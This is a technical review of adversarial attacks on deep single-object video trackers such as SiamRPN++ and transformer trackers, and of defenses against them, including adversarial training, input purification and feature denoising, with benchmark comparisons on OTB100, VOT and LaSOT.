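# Adversarial training and input purification defenses for single-object visual trackers

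## How a single-object tracker works and how it is attacked

Single-object tracking is the computer-vision task of following one object through a video, given only a box drawn around it in the first frame. The object can be anything, such as a face, a car or a dog, so a tracker cannot rely on a detector trained for one category. It has to search each later frame for whatever looks most like the patch inside the first box. Surveillance systems, drones, robots and self-driving cars use such trackers. The accurate ones are deep neural networks, and like other deep networks, they can produce badly wrong output when someone changes the pixels of a frame by amounts too small for a person to notice. Researchers call such a change an adversarial perturbation.

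Adversarial training and input purification have received most of the attention among defenses. Adversarial training trains a network on inputs perturbed to raise its loss (a measure of its error), so that similar inputs do less harm later. Input purification changes each image before the tracker processes it, to try to remove the perturbation while keeping the object. Both can lower accuracy on unattacked video. Purification also adds processing time to every frame, which matters because trackers usually have to keep up with a live camera.

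### From the template to the box

Most published defenses start from a Siamese tracker, a network that passes two images through the same layers and compares the outputs. *Fully-Convolutional Siamese Networks for Object Tracking* (Bertinetto, Valmadre and colleagues, 2016) describes a basic version, SiamFC. One input is the template, a patch from the first frame that contains the object and a margin of background, resized to 127 by 127 pixels. The other is the search region, a larger patch of the current frame cut around the last predicted box and resized to 255 by 255. The tracker ignores the rest of the image because objects rarely move far between neighboring frames.

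The shared layers turn both patches into feature maps, which are coarse grids of numbers describing shape, color and texture. The tracker then slides the template's features over those of the search region and computes a similarity at every position:

$$f(z,x)=\varphi(z)*\varphi(x)+b$$

Here $z$ is the template, $x$ the search region, $\varphi$ the shared network, $*$ the sliding comparison (cross-correlation) and $b$ a constant. SiamFC produces a 17 by 17 map of scores, and the peak marks the target's new position. It estimates the target's size only roughly, by repeating the search at a few scales.

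*SiamRPN++* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2018) introduced the tracker that recurs most often in the work on attacks and defenses. It uses a much deeper shared network, ResNet-50, and compares the two feature maps channel by channel at three depths. The results go to two output heads. The classification head scores how likely each position is to hold the object rather than background. The regression head outputs four numbers for each position, two that shift the center of the box and two that rescale its width and height. The tracker then takes the position with the highest classification score, applies the four regression numbers found there, and outputs the box (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2020, *Cooling-Shrinking Attack*). It also uses that box to set the location and size of the next search region.

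Transformer trackers extract features and compare the template with the search region at the same time. OSTrack, introduced in *Joint Feature Learning and Relation Modeling for Tracking* (2022), cuts the template and search region into small patches, turns each patch into a vector (a token), joins the two lists of tokens and processes them together. Each layer uses attention, which lets every token draw on every other, so the template and search region influence each other from the start. At the end, the tracker separates out the search tokens, arranges them in a grid again and passes the grid to a head that predicts the box (*Generalized Relation Modeling for Transformer Tracking*, 2023). The review *Visual Object Tracking across Diverse Data Modalities* (2024) describes a general move toward this one-stream design. One-stream trackers still use a template and a search region, and tracking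 in each frame still depends on the last box.

Other trackers update their model of the object while they run, using samples from recent frames. This helps when the object turns or changes shape, but under attack it can make tracking worse, because the tracker may learn from boxes that are already wrong. In *SPARK*, Guo, Xie and colleagues (2019) applied perturbations computed on fixed trackers to versions with online updating. Updating gave no protection with any of the three networks. The loss of precision grew from 29.8 to 37.1 percentage points with ResNet-50 and from 54.1 to 56.8 with MobileNet, and it stayed at about 78.5 with the small AlexNet.

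### How small errors add up

An image classifier starts afresh on each picture, but a tracker searches around its last predicted center, so its errors build up from frame to frame. For a 60-by-60-pixel object, the cropping rule of Bertinetto and colleagues adds a margin on each side equal to a quarter of the sum of the object's width and height, or 30 pixels. The template therefore covers 120 by 120 pixels of the original frame. The search region is larger in the ratio of 255 to 127, which makes it about 241 pixels wide, so it reaches roughly 120 pixels to either side of the last predicted center.

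Suppose an attack shifts the predicted box 6 pixels to the right relative to the object, and by another 6 pixels in each following frame. After ten frames the error is 60 pixels and the box no longer overlaps the object, but the tracker could still recover because the object remains in the search region. After about 20 frames the object's center crosses the edge of that region, and after 25 frames, less than a second at 30 frames per second, the whole object is outside. The tracker then compares the template only with background, and stopping the attack does not restore tracking unless the object moves back into the region.

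Attacks that shrink the predicted box speed this up, because the search region scales with the last prediction. If the box has shrunk to 30 pixels, the region is only about 120 pixels wide, and the same drift carries the object's center out of it after ten frames instead of 20. This is one plausible reason for a result in *Robust Tracking against Adversarial Attacks* (Jia, Ma and colleagues, 2020), which tested attacks on DaSiamRPN, an earlier relative of SiamRPN++. Attacking the regression head alone did more damage than attacking the classification head alone, and attacking both did the most.

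The feedback also lets the tracker find the object again if the perturbation fails for a few frames while the object is still in the region. *Robust Deep Object Tracking against Adversarial Attacks* (Jia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) gives this as a reason why attacks designed for still images do poorly on video.

### What the attacker knows and may change

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the tracker's architecture and weights and can compute how each pixel affects its output. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks that knowledge. Some black-box attackers send images to the tracker and observe the boxes it returns. Others compute a perturbation on their own tracker and use it against the target, but such perturbations can transfer poorly. Guo and colleagues found that perturbations computed on the AlexNet version of SiamRPN++ reduced that version's precision by 78.9 points but the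 ResNet-50 version's by only 2.0.

An untargeted attack only has to make the tracker lose the object, while a targeted attack must steer the predicted box along a path the attacker chooses, for instance to lead a drone away from the car it is following. Both face constraints that attacks on still images do not: the tracker has already processed earlier frames, later frames do not exist yet, and on live video the perturbation must be ready before the next frame arrives. These attacks also assume access to the digital image after the camera has recorded it, unlike attacks that use patterns printed on posters, which are a separate line of work.

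Most of these attacks keep every change in the perturbation $\delta$ within a fixed limit $\varepsilon$, written $\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$. With pixel values from 0 to 255, $\varepsilon=10$ means that no value may change by more than 10 levels. Other attacks, such as the one by Yan and colleagues, penalize the total size of the change instead of capping the change to each pixel.

The simplest white-box method is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It computes the gradient of the tracker's loss $L$ with respect to the input $x$, which shows for each pixel whether a brighter or a darker value would raise the loss, and then moves every pixel by the full limit in the harmful direction:

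$$x'=x+\varepsilon\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big)$$

The label $y$ stands for the correct output, here the true position and box. One step is fast but crude, because the gradient is accurate only near the starting image. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x_{m+1}=\Pi_\varepsilon\big(x_m+\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_m,y))\big)$$

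The projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ clips any pixel that has moved more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value back to the limit. PGD usually starts from a random point within the limit. A close variant, the basic iterative method (BIM), starts from the clean image.

Multi-step attacks harm trackers much more than single-step attacks. On the AlexNet version of SiamRPN++, Guo and colleagues measured a precision loss of 8.0 points under FGSM, which takes one step, and 72.1 points under BIM, which takes several. This comparison somewhat overstates BIM's advantage because its average perturbation was also larger (2.17 levels against 1.24). On the MobileNet version, the perturbations were nearly equal in size (1.07 and 1.00 levels), but precision still fell by 37.8 points under BIM and only 6.7 under FGSM. FGSM alone is therefore a weak test of a defense.

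The difficulty of the test also depends on which system the attacker computes the gradient on. In a non-adaptive attack, researchers compute it on the undefended tracker and then feed the finished perturbation to the defended one. An adaptive attack takes the defense into account, so it is a harder test.

### Five attacks that recur in tests of defenses

The cooling-shrinking attack (CSA) of Yan and colleagues trains a second network to produce perturbations for SiamRPN++. One term in the training loss lowers the classification scores where the object is, and another shrinks the predicted box. Once trained, the network takes less than 9 milliseconds to perturb a search region.

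SPARK, by Guo and colleagues, reuses the perturbation from previous frames and adds a small correction for the new frame. Because neighboring frames are similar, two gradient steps per frame are usually enough. The attack starts over every 30 frames, using ten steps.

RTAA, the attack in *Robust Tracking against Adversarial Attacks*, is an iterated gradient attack on both heads at once that changes each pixel by at most 10 levels. It too starts each frame from the previous frame's perturbation.

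*IoU Attack* (Jia, Song and colleagues, 2021) is a black-box method that needs only the boxes the tracker returns. It tries several random perturbations of equal strength, keeps the one that makes the tracker's box overlap least with the boxes predicted on clean frames, adds a little more noise and repeats. This takes many queries to the tracker per frame.

The diminishing-feature attack (DFA), which Suttapak and colleagues published in 2022, targets the tracker's internal features. *Enhancing Tracking Robustness with Auxiliary Adversarial Defense Networks* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes it as reducing the difference between the object's features and the background's.

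### Benchmarks and scores

Nearly all the results come from four collections of video with hand-drawn boxes. OTB100 has 100 videos of everyday scenes, and UAV123 has 123 filmed from low-flying drones. LaSOT has 1,400 videos (280 of them for testing) that average more than 2,500 frames, so an early mistake can lower the score over many frames. The VOT benchmarks come from a yearly competition; the 2016, 2018 and 2019 editions have 60 short, difficult videos each.

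On OTB100, UAV123 and LaSOT, researchers start the tracker once per video, let it run to the end, and report two main scores. Precision is the share of frames in which the predicted center lies within a set distance of the true one, usually 20 pixels. The success score is based on intersection over union (IoU), which is the area shared by the predicted and true boxes divided by the total area they cover. It is the area under the curve that shows the share of frames whose IoU exceeds each threshold between 0 and 1. In the drift example above, the fourth frame has a center error of 24 pixels and counts as a miss for precision, though its IoU is still 0.43. LaSOT results often use normalized precision, which measures the center error relative to the object's size, so the same error in pixels counts more for a smaller object.

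Unlike OTB, VOT restarts the tracker from the true box when it loses the object and records a failure. Accuracy is the average overlap while the tracker holds the object, and robustness is a failure rate, so lower is better. Because of the restarts, a score based only on overlap misses much of the damage from an attack. Liang, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Adversarial Attacks for Visual Object Tracking*, attacked SiamFC and reduced its success score on OTB100 from 0.53 to 0.15. On VOT2018, average overlap fell only from 0.49 to 0.42, but the number of failures rose from 48 to 246.

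The main VOT score, expected average overlap (EAO), also accounts for failures. It estimates a tracker's average overlap on a video of typical length without restarts, counting every frame after a loss as zero. A tracker that holds the object with an overlap of 0.6 and loses it a quarter of the way through a video averages 0.15 for that video. EAO can therefore fall sharply while accuracy changes little. When Jia and colleagues tested SiamRPN++ on VOT2018 under the IoU Attack, accuracy fell from 0.602 to 0.568, failures rose from 51 to 250 (more than four per video), and EAO fell from 0.413 to 0.129.

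Ordinary noise also lowers EAO. In the 2024 tests by Jia and colleagues, random noise as strong as their attack lowered the EAO of SiamRPN++ on VOT2018 from 0.415 to 0.284, while the attack lowered it to 0.082. A drop in EAO therefore doesn't prove that an attack is well designed, and a defense that slightly blurs or distorts clean frames can lower EAO substantially.

The table shows how four of the attacks affect an undefended SiamRPN++. The CSA figures come from Yan and colleagues, the RTAA figures from Jia and colleagues (2024), and the DFA figures and the IoU Attack's OTB100 result from Wu and colleagues.

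| Attack on the search region | Success score, OTB100 | EAO, VOT2018 |
|---|---|---|
| CSA | 0.696 → 0.349 | 0.414 → 0.073 |
| RTAA | 0.695 → 0.038 | 0.415 → 0.082 |
| IoU Attack | 0.695 → 0.499 | 0.413 → 0.129 |
| DFA | 0.695 → 0.336 | 0.352 → 0.071 |

SPARK is missing because Guo and colleagues reported precision instead. On OTB100, the attack lowered the precision of the ResNet-50 version from 87.8% to 58.0%. Clean scores also vary between papers, so a defense should be compared with the baseline in its own paper. For example, Wu and colleagues measured a clean EAO of 0.352 for a tracker that scores about 0.414 elsewhere.

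RTAA stands out on OTB100, where it reduces SiamRPN++'s score to almost zero. Transformers do slightly better. Under the same attack, the score of TransT, which combines convolutional features with attention, fell from 0.689 to 0.164. The damage also depends on which image is perturbed. When Yan and colleagues perturbed only the template, once, SiamRPN++ kept a success score of 0.527 on OTB100. Perturbing both the template and the search region lowered the score to 0.324, barely below the score from perturbing the search region alone.

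### Where a defense can act

*LRR* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2024) lists two main ways to make image classifiers robust: adversarial training and input preprocessing. Trackers allow two more, one because they compare features and the other because their outputs form a path through time.

A defense can change the tracker's weights by training it on perturbed video. This adds no computation per frame, but every tracker that needs protection must be retrained. A defense can instead change the input by placing a filter or a generative model in front of the tracker. This leaves the weights alone and may work for several trackers, but it adds computation to each frame. A third kind of defense acts on the features inside the network, which the perturbation must alter to disturb the matching. A fourth acts on the output, rejecting or correcting a box that the object is unlikely to have reached since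 the last frame. SiamFC already does a crude version of this with a cosine window, which lowers the scores of positions far from the previous one.

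## Adversarial training with the tracker's own loss

Adversarial training perturbs each pair of template and search region to raise the tracker's loss as much as possible, then adjusts the tracker's weights to lower the loss on the perturbed pair.

### The min-max problem

For an image classifier, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, write this as a maximum inside a minimum:

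$$\min_\theta\sum_i\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),y_i\big)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights of the network $f_\theta$, $x_i$ and $y_i$ for a training image and its label, $\ell$ for the loss, and $\Delta$ for the set of permitted perturbations. The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is the training. A tracker has two input images and two output heads, so its version has more parts:

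$$\min_\theta\sum_i\max_{\|\delta_z\|_\infty\le\varepsilon_z,\;\|\delta_x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon_x}\Big[L_{cls}+\lambda L_{reg}\Big]\quad\text{for}\quad f_\theta(z_i+\delta_z,\;x_i+\delta_x)$$

The template $z_i$ and the search region $x_i$ each have their own perturbation and limit, and $\lambda$ weights the regression loss relative to the classification loss. Setting $\varepsilon_z=0$ leaves the template clean. Wu and colleagues use a version with a perturbed search region, but they train a filter (AADN) in front of the tracker and keep the tracker's weights fixed.

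Finding the exact maximum is impractical for networks of this size, so training runs an attack and treats its result as the worst case. The choice of attack therefore largely determines what the tracker learns to resist.

### Which image and which loss to attack

The search region is the obvious choice to perturb in training, because CSA did most of its damage there. Perturbing the template as well adds almost no computation, because one backward pass through the tracker gives the gradients for both images. If only the search region is perturbed, the tracker learns to match a perturbed patch to a clean template. Perturbing both also teaches it to handle a perturbed template, which would otherwise affect every later frame. A Siamese tracker uses the same layers for both images, so even training on perturbed search regions alone changes how it encodes the template.

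The labels also differ from a classifier's, which has one per image. A tracker scores many candidate positions, and Jia and colleagues point out that an attack must make it score many of them wrongly at once. During training, the hand-drawn box shows which candidates are correct. The simulated attacker is therefore better informed than a real one using RTAA, which has no such box on new video and has to label candidates by their overlap with the tracker's last prediction.

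The inner attack can raise the classification loss, the regression loss or their sum. Wu and colleagues trained with each option and tested the results against the CSA attack on OTB100. With their filter on the search region, the success score rose from 0.349 to 0.561 after training on the sum, 0.554 on the classification loss and 0.539 on the regression loss. The order was the same when the filter cleaned the template or both images.

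Training with the regression loss alone therefore produced the weakest defense, although attacking the regression head does more harm than attacking the classification head. The experiment's design may explain this. Wu and colleagues changed both the loss that guides the attack and the loss that trains the filter, so the regression-only filter never learned from classification errors, and CSA works partly by lowering classification scores. The differences are also small, at most 0.026. Summing the two losses is a sensible default, but this experiment is weak evidence about how much the choice of loss matters.

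### One step, many steps or a trained generator

The inner attack must run again for every batch of training images. According to Wong and colleagues, an attack with $N$ gradient steps makes training about $N$ times slower.

Chen and colleagues timed attacks on the ResNet-50 version of SiamRPN++. RTAA took 215 milliseconds per frame with its ten steps, SPARK took 76, and CSA's trained generator took 4. They trained their own defense on roughly 490,000 samples. At those speeds, perturbing that many samples one at a time would take about 29 hours with RTAA and 33 minutes with the generator. Batching the samples would shorten both times.

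However, the generator has to be trained in advance against a particular tracker, and once that tracker's weights change, the generator's perturbations are no longer the worst ones within the limit. Unless the generator is retrained during adversarial training, the tracker learns to resist one fixed source of perturbations, which is easier than solving the min-max problem.

A single FGSM step is cheap and uses the current weights, but researchers long considered it too weak for training. Wong and colleagues made it work with a small change, a method that later papers call Fast-AT. For each image, it draws a random starting perturbation within the limit, takes one gradient step of size $\alpha$, and clips the result:

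$$\delta_0\sim U(-\varepsilon,\varepsilon),\qquad \delta=\mathrm{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]}\Big(\delta_0+\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta}\,\ell(f_\theta(x+\delta_0),y)\big)\Big)$$

It then updates the weights on $x+\delta$. This takes two backward passes per batch, so an epoch requires as much computation as two ordinary ones.

Wong and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR10, a collection of small images in ten categories, with perturbations limited to 8 levels. A classifier trained with plain FGSM, always starting from zero, was right on 85% of clean images but on none of those perturbed by a 50-step PGD attack. With a random start, accuracy under PGD was 44% for a step of 8 levels and 46% for a step of 10, but it fell to zero for a step of 16. Wong and colleagues call this failure catastrophic overfitting, in which the network learns to handle the narrow set of perturbations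 it sees in training but fails against others. The set is narrow with a step of 16 because the perturbation of every pixel value ends at exactly $+8$ or $-8$, wherever it starts. With a step of 10, it can end between those limits. For example, a perturbation that starts at $-6$ and moves up ends at $+4$.

Wong and colleagues describe Fast-AT as being as effective as PGD training, which is true when it is compared with the best-known earlier PGD result (45.8%) but not with their own sped-up PGD run (50.7%). That run scored between four and five points higher than Fast-AT but took 69 minutes, nearly six times as long as Fast-AT's 12.

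*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) found that a random start does not prevent catastrophic overfitting when the perturbation limit is larger. The proposed explanation is that a random start helps by making the final perturbation smaller on average. With a limit and a step of 8 levels, for example, the average change to a pixel value is 6 levels instead of 8. Smaller perturbations help because a single gradient step treats the loss as a straight line, which is more accurate over short distances.

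This matters for trackers because attacks on them often use large limits. Wu and colleagues trained AADN in the style of Fast-AT with a limit of 2.5 levels, while RTAA can change each pixel by up to 10 levels. The published AADN procedure leaves out the final clipping, so some values can move by as much as 5 levels. The results therefore don't show whether single-step training of a tracker would remain stable at 10.

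### What fine-tuning did to SiamRPN++

Chen and colleagues report the most detailed results for adversarially trained trackers, which they used as baselines for their own defense, LRR. They continued training two versions of SiamRPN++, one with the ResNet-50 network and one with the smaller MobileNetV2, on a mixture of clean and perturbed examples. Each version was trained separately with perturbations from FGSM, PGD and CSA. This training is milder than the min-max problem, which uses only worst-case examples, because the mixture includes clean ones. The table gives precision on OTB100 in percent.

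| Tracker and training | Clean | RTAA | IoU Attack | CSA | SPARK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, original | 91.4 | 32.7 | 75.9 | 47.2 | 69.8 |
| ResNet-50, FGSM examples | 85.1 | 53.5 | 77.6 | 60.7 | 69.6 |
| ResNet-50, PGD examples | 81.8 | 50.2 | 76.8 | 62.3 | 61.0 |
| ResNet-50, CSA examples | 84.3 | 52.2 | 77.2 | 80.9 | 65.1 |
| MobileNetV2, original | 85.5 | 25.6 | 67.8 | 40.9 | 32.2 |
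| MobileNetV2, FGSM examples | 79.4 | 35.6 | 72.6 | 63.1 | 30.1 |
| MobileNetV2, PGD examples | 77.7 | 34.9 | 72.0 | 73.0 | 23.9 |
| MobileNetV2, CSA examples | 79.4 | 34.2 | 60.2 | 76.6 | 35.7 |

All six fine-tuned trackers lost between 6 and 10 points on clean video. The drop varied with the benchmark. PGD training lowered the clean precision of the ResNet-50 tracker only from 79.5% to 79.4% on the drone videos of UAV123, but it lowered EAO by about a fifth on VOT2019, from 0.277 to 0.218.

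Training on CSA examples worked well against CSA. The ResNet-50 tracker scored 80.9% under that attack, only 3.4 points below its own clean score. PGD training also helped against CSA, especially on MobileNetV2, where precision rose from 40.9% to 73.0%. Protection against the other attacks was much weaker. Under the IoU Attack, the ResNet-50 tracker gained less than two points from any of the three types of training. The MobileNetV2 tracker trained on CSA examples became more vulnerable to the IoU Attack on all three benchmarks, with precision on UAV123 falling from 66.2% to 56.4%.

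Fine-tuning gave its worst results under SPARK. Of the 18 scores under this attack (two trackers, three kinds of training and three benchmarks), fine-tuning improved three, left one unchanged and lowered 14. PGD training lowered all six of its scores, which is surprising because SPARK, like PGD, computes its perturbations by repeated gradient steps.

Chen and colleagues call the fine-tuned trackers ineffective against both RTAA and SPARK. For RTAA, their VOT2019 results support this conclusion better than their OTB100 results do. On OTB100, fine-tuning raised the ResNet-50 tracker's precision under RTAA by 17 to 21 points, though it remained about 32 points below the fine-tuned trackers' clean scores. On VOT2019, EAO under RTAA rose from 0.080 to at most 0.100.

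Whether fine-tuning is worthwhile depends on how often a particular attack occurs. On OTB100, training on CSA examples lowered the ResNet-50 tracker's precision by 7.1 points on clean video and raised it by 33.7 points under CSA. If CSA were the only threat, mean precision across all videos would improve when more than about 17% of them were attacked. Training on FGSM examples lowered precision by 6.3 points on clean video and raised it by only 1.7 points under the IoU Attack, so the break-even point for that attack is about 79%.

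Jia and colleagues report another baseline, an adversarially trained SiamRPN++. Under their own RTAA attack on OTB100, it had a success score of 0.268 and a precision of 31.8%, compared with 0.038 and 3.3% for the original tracker. Blurring each frame with a Gaussian filter, which requires no retraining, did better, with a success score of 0.340. Jia and colleagues don't report the trained tracker's score on clean video, so it is unknown how much accuracy, if any, the training sacrificed there.

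The RTAA results from the two papers aren't directly comparable, because the attack was evidently much weaker in the tests by Chen and colleagues. The undefended ResNet-50 tracker's precision under attack was 32.7% in their tests but only 3.3% in those by Jia and colleagues. The reason for the gap isn't clear, since Chen and colleagues ran the released RTAA code with the usual ten steps and 10-level limit. Some of the protection they measured might disappear against a full-strength attack.

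Both teams were presenting a rival defense, so neither had much reason to tune adversarial training carefully. Neither paper reports the perturbation limit or the number of gradient steps used in training. Such settings can decide whether the training works. In the CIFAR10 tests by Wong and colleagues, changing the step size from 10 levels to 16 reduced accuracy under attack from 46% to zero. These baselines show what a modest attempt at adversarial training achieves, but they are poor evidence of the best it could do.

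### Why protection stays close to the training attack

Neither team ran an experiment to explain this pattern, so the explanations below are inferences from the scores.

Each kind of training may cover only one family of perturbations. Chen and colleagues compared attacked frames with clean ones and saw that CSA, SPARK and the IoU Attack leave different textures. A tracker trained on one generator's output could learn to ignore that generator's texture without becoming less sensitive to others. This fits the large gain from CSA training under CSA and its small or negative effect under the IoU Attack. The SPARK results fit less well. PGD and SPARK both follow the gradient of the tracker's loss, so PGD should have more in common with SPARK than with CSA, yet PGD training helped against CSA and hurt against SPARK. This may be partly because Chen and colleagues ran SPARK as a targeted attack,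 whereas standard PGD training uses perturbations that only raise the loss.

Another possible explanation is that training uses isolated pairs of images, while SPARK and RTAA build up their perturbations over many frames. SPARK takes 68 gradient steps over each 30-frame cycle, whereas a PGD example in training is typically built from scratch in far fewer. Training on isolated pairs also leaves out the feedback through the search region, because the object is always inside that region, however badly the tracker did on the previous pair. The tracker may therefore learn to keep its loss low on any single frame without learning to recover from its own small errors.

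The object's position within the search region is probably a smaller part of the problem, because ordinary SiamRPN++ training already shifts the object off center at random to keep the tracker from learning to predict the middle. The build-up over frames cannot be the whole explanation, because RTAA also carries its perturbation from frame to frame, and fine-tuning helped against RTAA on OTB100.

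The way Chen and colleagues ran the attacks may matter as much. For CSA, they used the generator that its inventors had released, which had never been trained against the fine-tuned weights. Any large change to the weights might weaken its perturbations, just as perturbations computed on one network often transfer poorly to another. RTAA and SPARK compute fresh gradients on a tracker, and Chen and colleagues do not state whether they used the original weights or the fine-tuned ones. If they used the fine-tuned ones, part of the gap between the columns would arise because RTAA and SPARK were computed against the defended tracker, making them harder tests than CSA.

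Two experiments would help separate these explanations. Researchers could train a tracker on short video clips, carrying the perturbation and the predicted box from each frame to the next, and see whether protection against SPARK improves. They could also retrain CSA's generator against a fine-tuned tracker and see how much of the 80.9% remains. A different approach addresses the matching step more directly by adding a term to the training loss that keeps the features of perturbed images close to those of clean ones.

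### Adversarial learning for occlusion and failed sensors

Some trackers use adversarial learning for purposes other than defense. VITAL, a 2018 tracker, trains a second network to mask some of the object's features so that the tracker learns not to rely on just a few of them. This is meant to help it follow an object that changes appearance or is partly hidden.

*Active Adversarial Perturbation-driven Associative Memory Retrieval for RGB-Event Visual Object Tracking* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) offers a recent example, APRTrack, which combines an ordinary color camera with an event camera that records changes in brightness at each pixel instead of whole frames. During training, a small gating network selects whether to keep both inputs, remove the color image or remove the event data. Another component hides a continuous window in the region of the object. The gradient reaches both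 components with its sign reversed, so the same training step that adjusts the tracker to lower the tracking loss pushes them toward choices that raise it. Both components are switched off when the tracker is in use.

This is also a min-max problem, but here $\Delta$ contains missing sensors and hidden regions, which occur without any attacker. Wang and colleagues designed the training for those conditions, and it does not include perturbations of a few intensity levels spread across the image. Good results on hidden objects or failed sensors are therefore not evidence that the tracker resists attacks such as RTAA or SPARK.

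### Transformer trackers

The adversarially trained trackers described above are all versions of SiamRPN++. A limited search of 2025 and 2026 preprints found no transformer tracker trained this way, only new attacks, so it is unclear whether adversarial training would have the same benefits and drawbacks for transformer trackers.

One of those attacks, from *When Efficiency Becomes Fragility* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), targets transformer trackers for drones that save computation by skipping some of their layers. Small gating modules switch each of these layers on or off depending on the input, and the attack trains a generator to flip the gates. On DTB70, a collection of 70 drone videos, one such tracker, AVTrack, had a precision of 84.3% on clean video, which fell to 53.3% under FGSM, 19.0% under RTAA and 16.1% under the generator. The tracker still processed 62.5 frames per second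 with the generator running, against 4.6 under RTAA. A generator this fast would be a convenient source of training examples, but as with CSA training, the tracker may learn to resist that generator and little else.

Most of the damage to AVTrack came through the gates that choose which layers to run. When Liang and colleagues gave the tracker the perturbed frames but forced it to run the layers it would have used on clean ones, its success score on DTB70 rose from 8.2% to 50.4%, compared with 65.0% on clean video. Adversarial training of such a tracker would therefore have to stabilize the gates as well as the features. Single-step training could struggle to do this because it approximates the loss as linear and so cannot anticipate the jump in output when a gate flips. For future work, Liang and colleagues suggest adversarial training with an added term that accounts for the routing.

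## Defenses that act on the tracker's features

Some defenses protect the matching step by penalizing changes in the features. Others filter the features between layers, or train an image filter based on its effect on the features instead of the pixels. Most of these ideas come from image classification, where researchers have measured them more carefully than in tracking.

### Why a small change grows

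The first layer of ResNet-50 computes each of its outputs as a weighted sum of 147 pixel values, a 7-by-7 patch in three colors. Suppose all the weights have the same size $w$. If random noise raises or lowers each value by one level, most of the changes cancel, and the sum typically moves by about $12w$ (the square root of 147 is about 12). An attacker who raises every value with a positive weight by one level and lowers every value with a negative weight by one level moves the sum by $147w$. The attacker can't do this to every sum at once, because neighboring sums share pixels, but can use the gradient to find which combination of changes does the most harm after all the layers.

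Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, measured the growth in Inception-v3, an image classifier. They gave the network a clean image $x$ and an altered copy $x_p$, and computed the relative difference between the features $f_l$ at each layer $l$:

$$E_l(x_p,x)=\frac{\|f_l(x_p)-f_l(x)\|}{\|f_l(x)\|}$$

They then cleaned the attacked images with a network trained to restore the original pixels. This greatly reduced the pixel difference, but the remaining difference grew from layer to layer. By the top layer, it was close to the difference caused by the uncleaned attack and far above that caused by random noise.

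Pixel error can be a misleading measure of how well a denoiser protects a classifier. Against perturbations of up to 16 levels, one of their denoisers left a pixel error of 0.016 and another left 0.036. The classifier was right on 13.8% of images from the first denoiser and 36.7% from the second, compared with 14.4% when no denoiser was used.

Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, saw a similar effect when they visualized ResNet-50's features. On clean images, strong values appeared mostly on meaningful parts of the scene, while on attacked images they also appeared in irrelevant regions. They warn that this noise is hard to compare between networks, because changing the architecture or training can also change the scale of the features. A defended network's features may therefore change less under attack only because their values are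 smaller.

### A denoiser trained on features

Liao and colleagues kept the denoiser in front of the classifier but changed its training loss. Instead of comparing the denoised image $\hat{x}$ with the clean one pixel by pixel, they compared what the classifier computes from each:

$$L=\|f_l(\hat{x})-f_l(x)\|$$

The classifier's weights stay fixed, and training needs no labels. One version took $f_l$ from the last convolutional layer and another from the raw class scores. The table gives accuracy in percent for perturbations of up to 16 levels.

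| Denoiser's training target | Clean | Attacks using the protected classifier | Attacks using a different classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| No denoiser | 76.7 | 14.4 | 41.0 |
| Pixels | 75.3 | 13.8 | 55.7 |
| Features | 76.1 | 67.4 | 71.8 |
| Class scores | 76.2 | 69.2 | 72.2 |

All these attacks were non-adaptive, even when the attacker had the classifier's weights.

The images from the score-trained denoiser contained more pixel noise than the attacked ones. The denoiser removed part of the perturbation and added changes that helped the classifier. These changes also helped other networks. A denoiser trained with Inception-v3 raised a ResNet's accuracy under attack from 38.4% to 71.7%, close to the 72.9% the ResNet reached with a denoiser trained for it. The denoiser also worked on kinds of object missing from its training images, which is useful for tracking.

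The feature-trained version won a 2017 defense competition with 107 teams but did poorly in later tests. Xie and colleagues tested it against the five best attacks from the same competition, allowing each pixel to change by up to 32 levels, twice the limit used in its training. They counted an image as correct only if the classifier got all five attacked copies right. Accuracy was 0.04%, and leaving out the two most damaging attacks raised it only to 13.4%. *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* (2018) presents targeted examples that fool the guided denoiser while changing no pixel by more than 4 levels.

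### Denoising blocks between the layers

Xie and colleagues put the filter inside the network. Their best version replaces the feature vector at each position with a weighted average over all positions:

$$y_i=\frac{1}{C(x)}\sum_j f(x_i,x_j)\,x_j,\qquad f(x_i,x_j)=e^{\theta(x_i)^{T}\phi(x_j)/\sqrt{d}}$$

Here $x_i$ is the feature vector at position $i$. The functions $\theta$ and $\phi$ are learned projections, $d$ is the number of channels, and $C(x)$ makes the weights sum to one. Positions with similar features get large weights, so noise that differs among them partly cancels.

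Averaging can also remove useful detail. The block therefore passes the average through a learned 1-by-1 convolution $W$, which mixes channels at each position, and adds the result to the original features, giving $x_i+Wy_i$. Removing the convolution lowered accuracy under a 100-step attack computed through the blocks from 45.5% to 36.8%. Without the added original features, the network failed to train.

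Every network in these tests also went through adversarial training, which accounted for most of their robustness. Against the five competition attacks, an adversarially trained ResNet-152 scored 43.1% without any blocks and 46.4% with four. Four blocks without the averaging step scored 44.1%, so averaging added only about two points. With a block after every group of layers, accuracy reached 49.5%. Simpler filters that averaged only neighboring positions scored between 43.6% and 44.4%, no clear improvement over the blocks without averaging.

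The blocks recovered a little of the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training. ResNet-152 scored 78.9% on clean images after ordinary training, 62.3% after adversarial training, and 65.3% after adversarial training with the blocks. Without the blocks, adversarial training took about 52 hours on 128 graphics processors because each update needed a 30-step attack.

This averaging closely resembles the attention in transformer trackers. Attention alone is clearly not enough, since RTAA did so much damage to TransT. Adversarial training may also be needed, as Xie and colleagues did not test the blocks under attack without it.

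### Feature-regularized training for trackers

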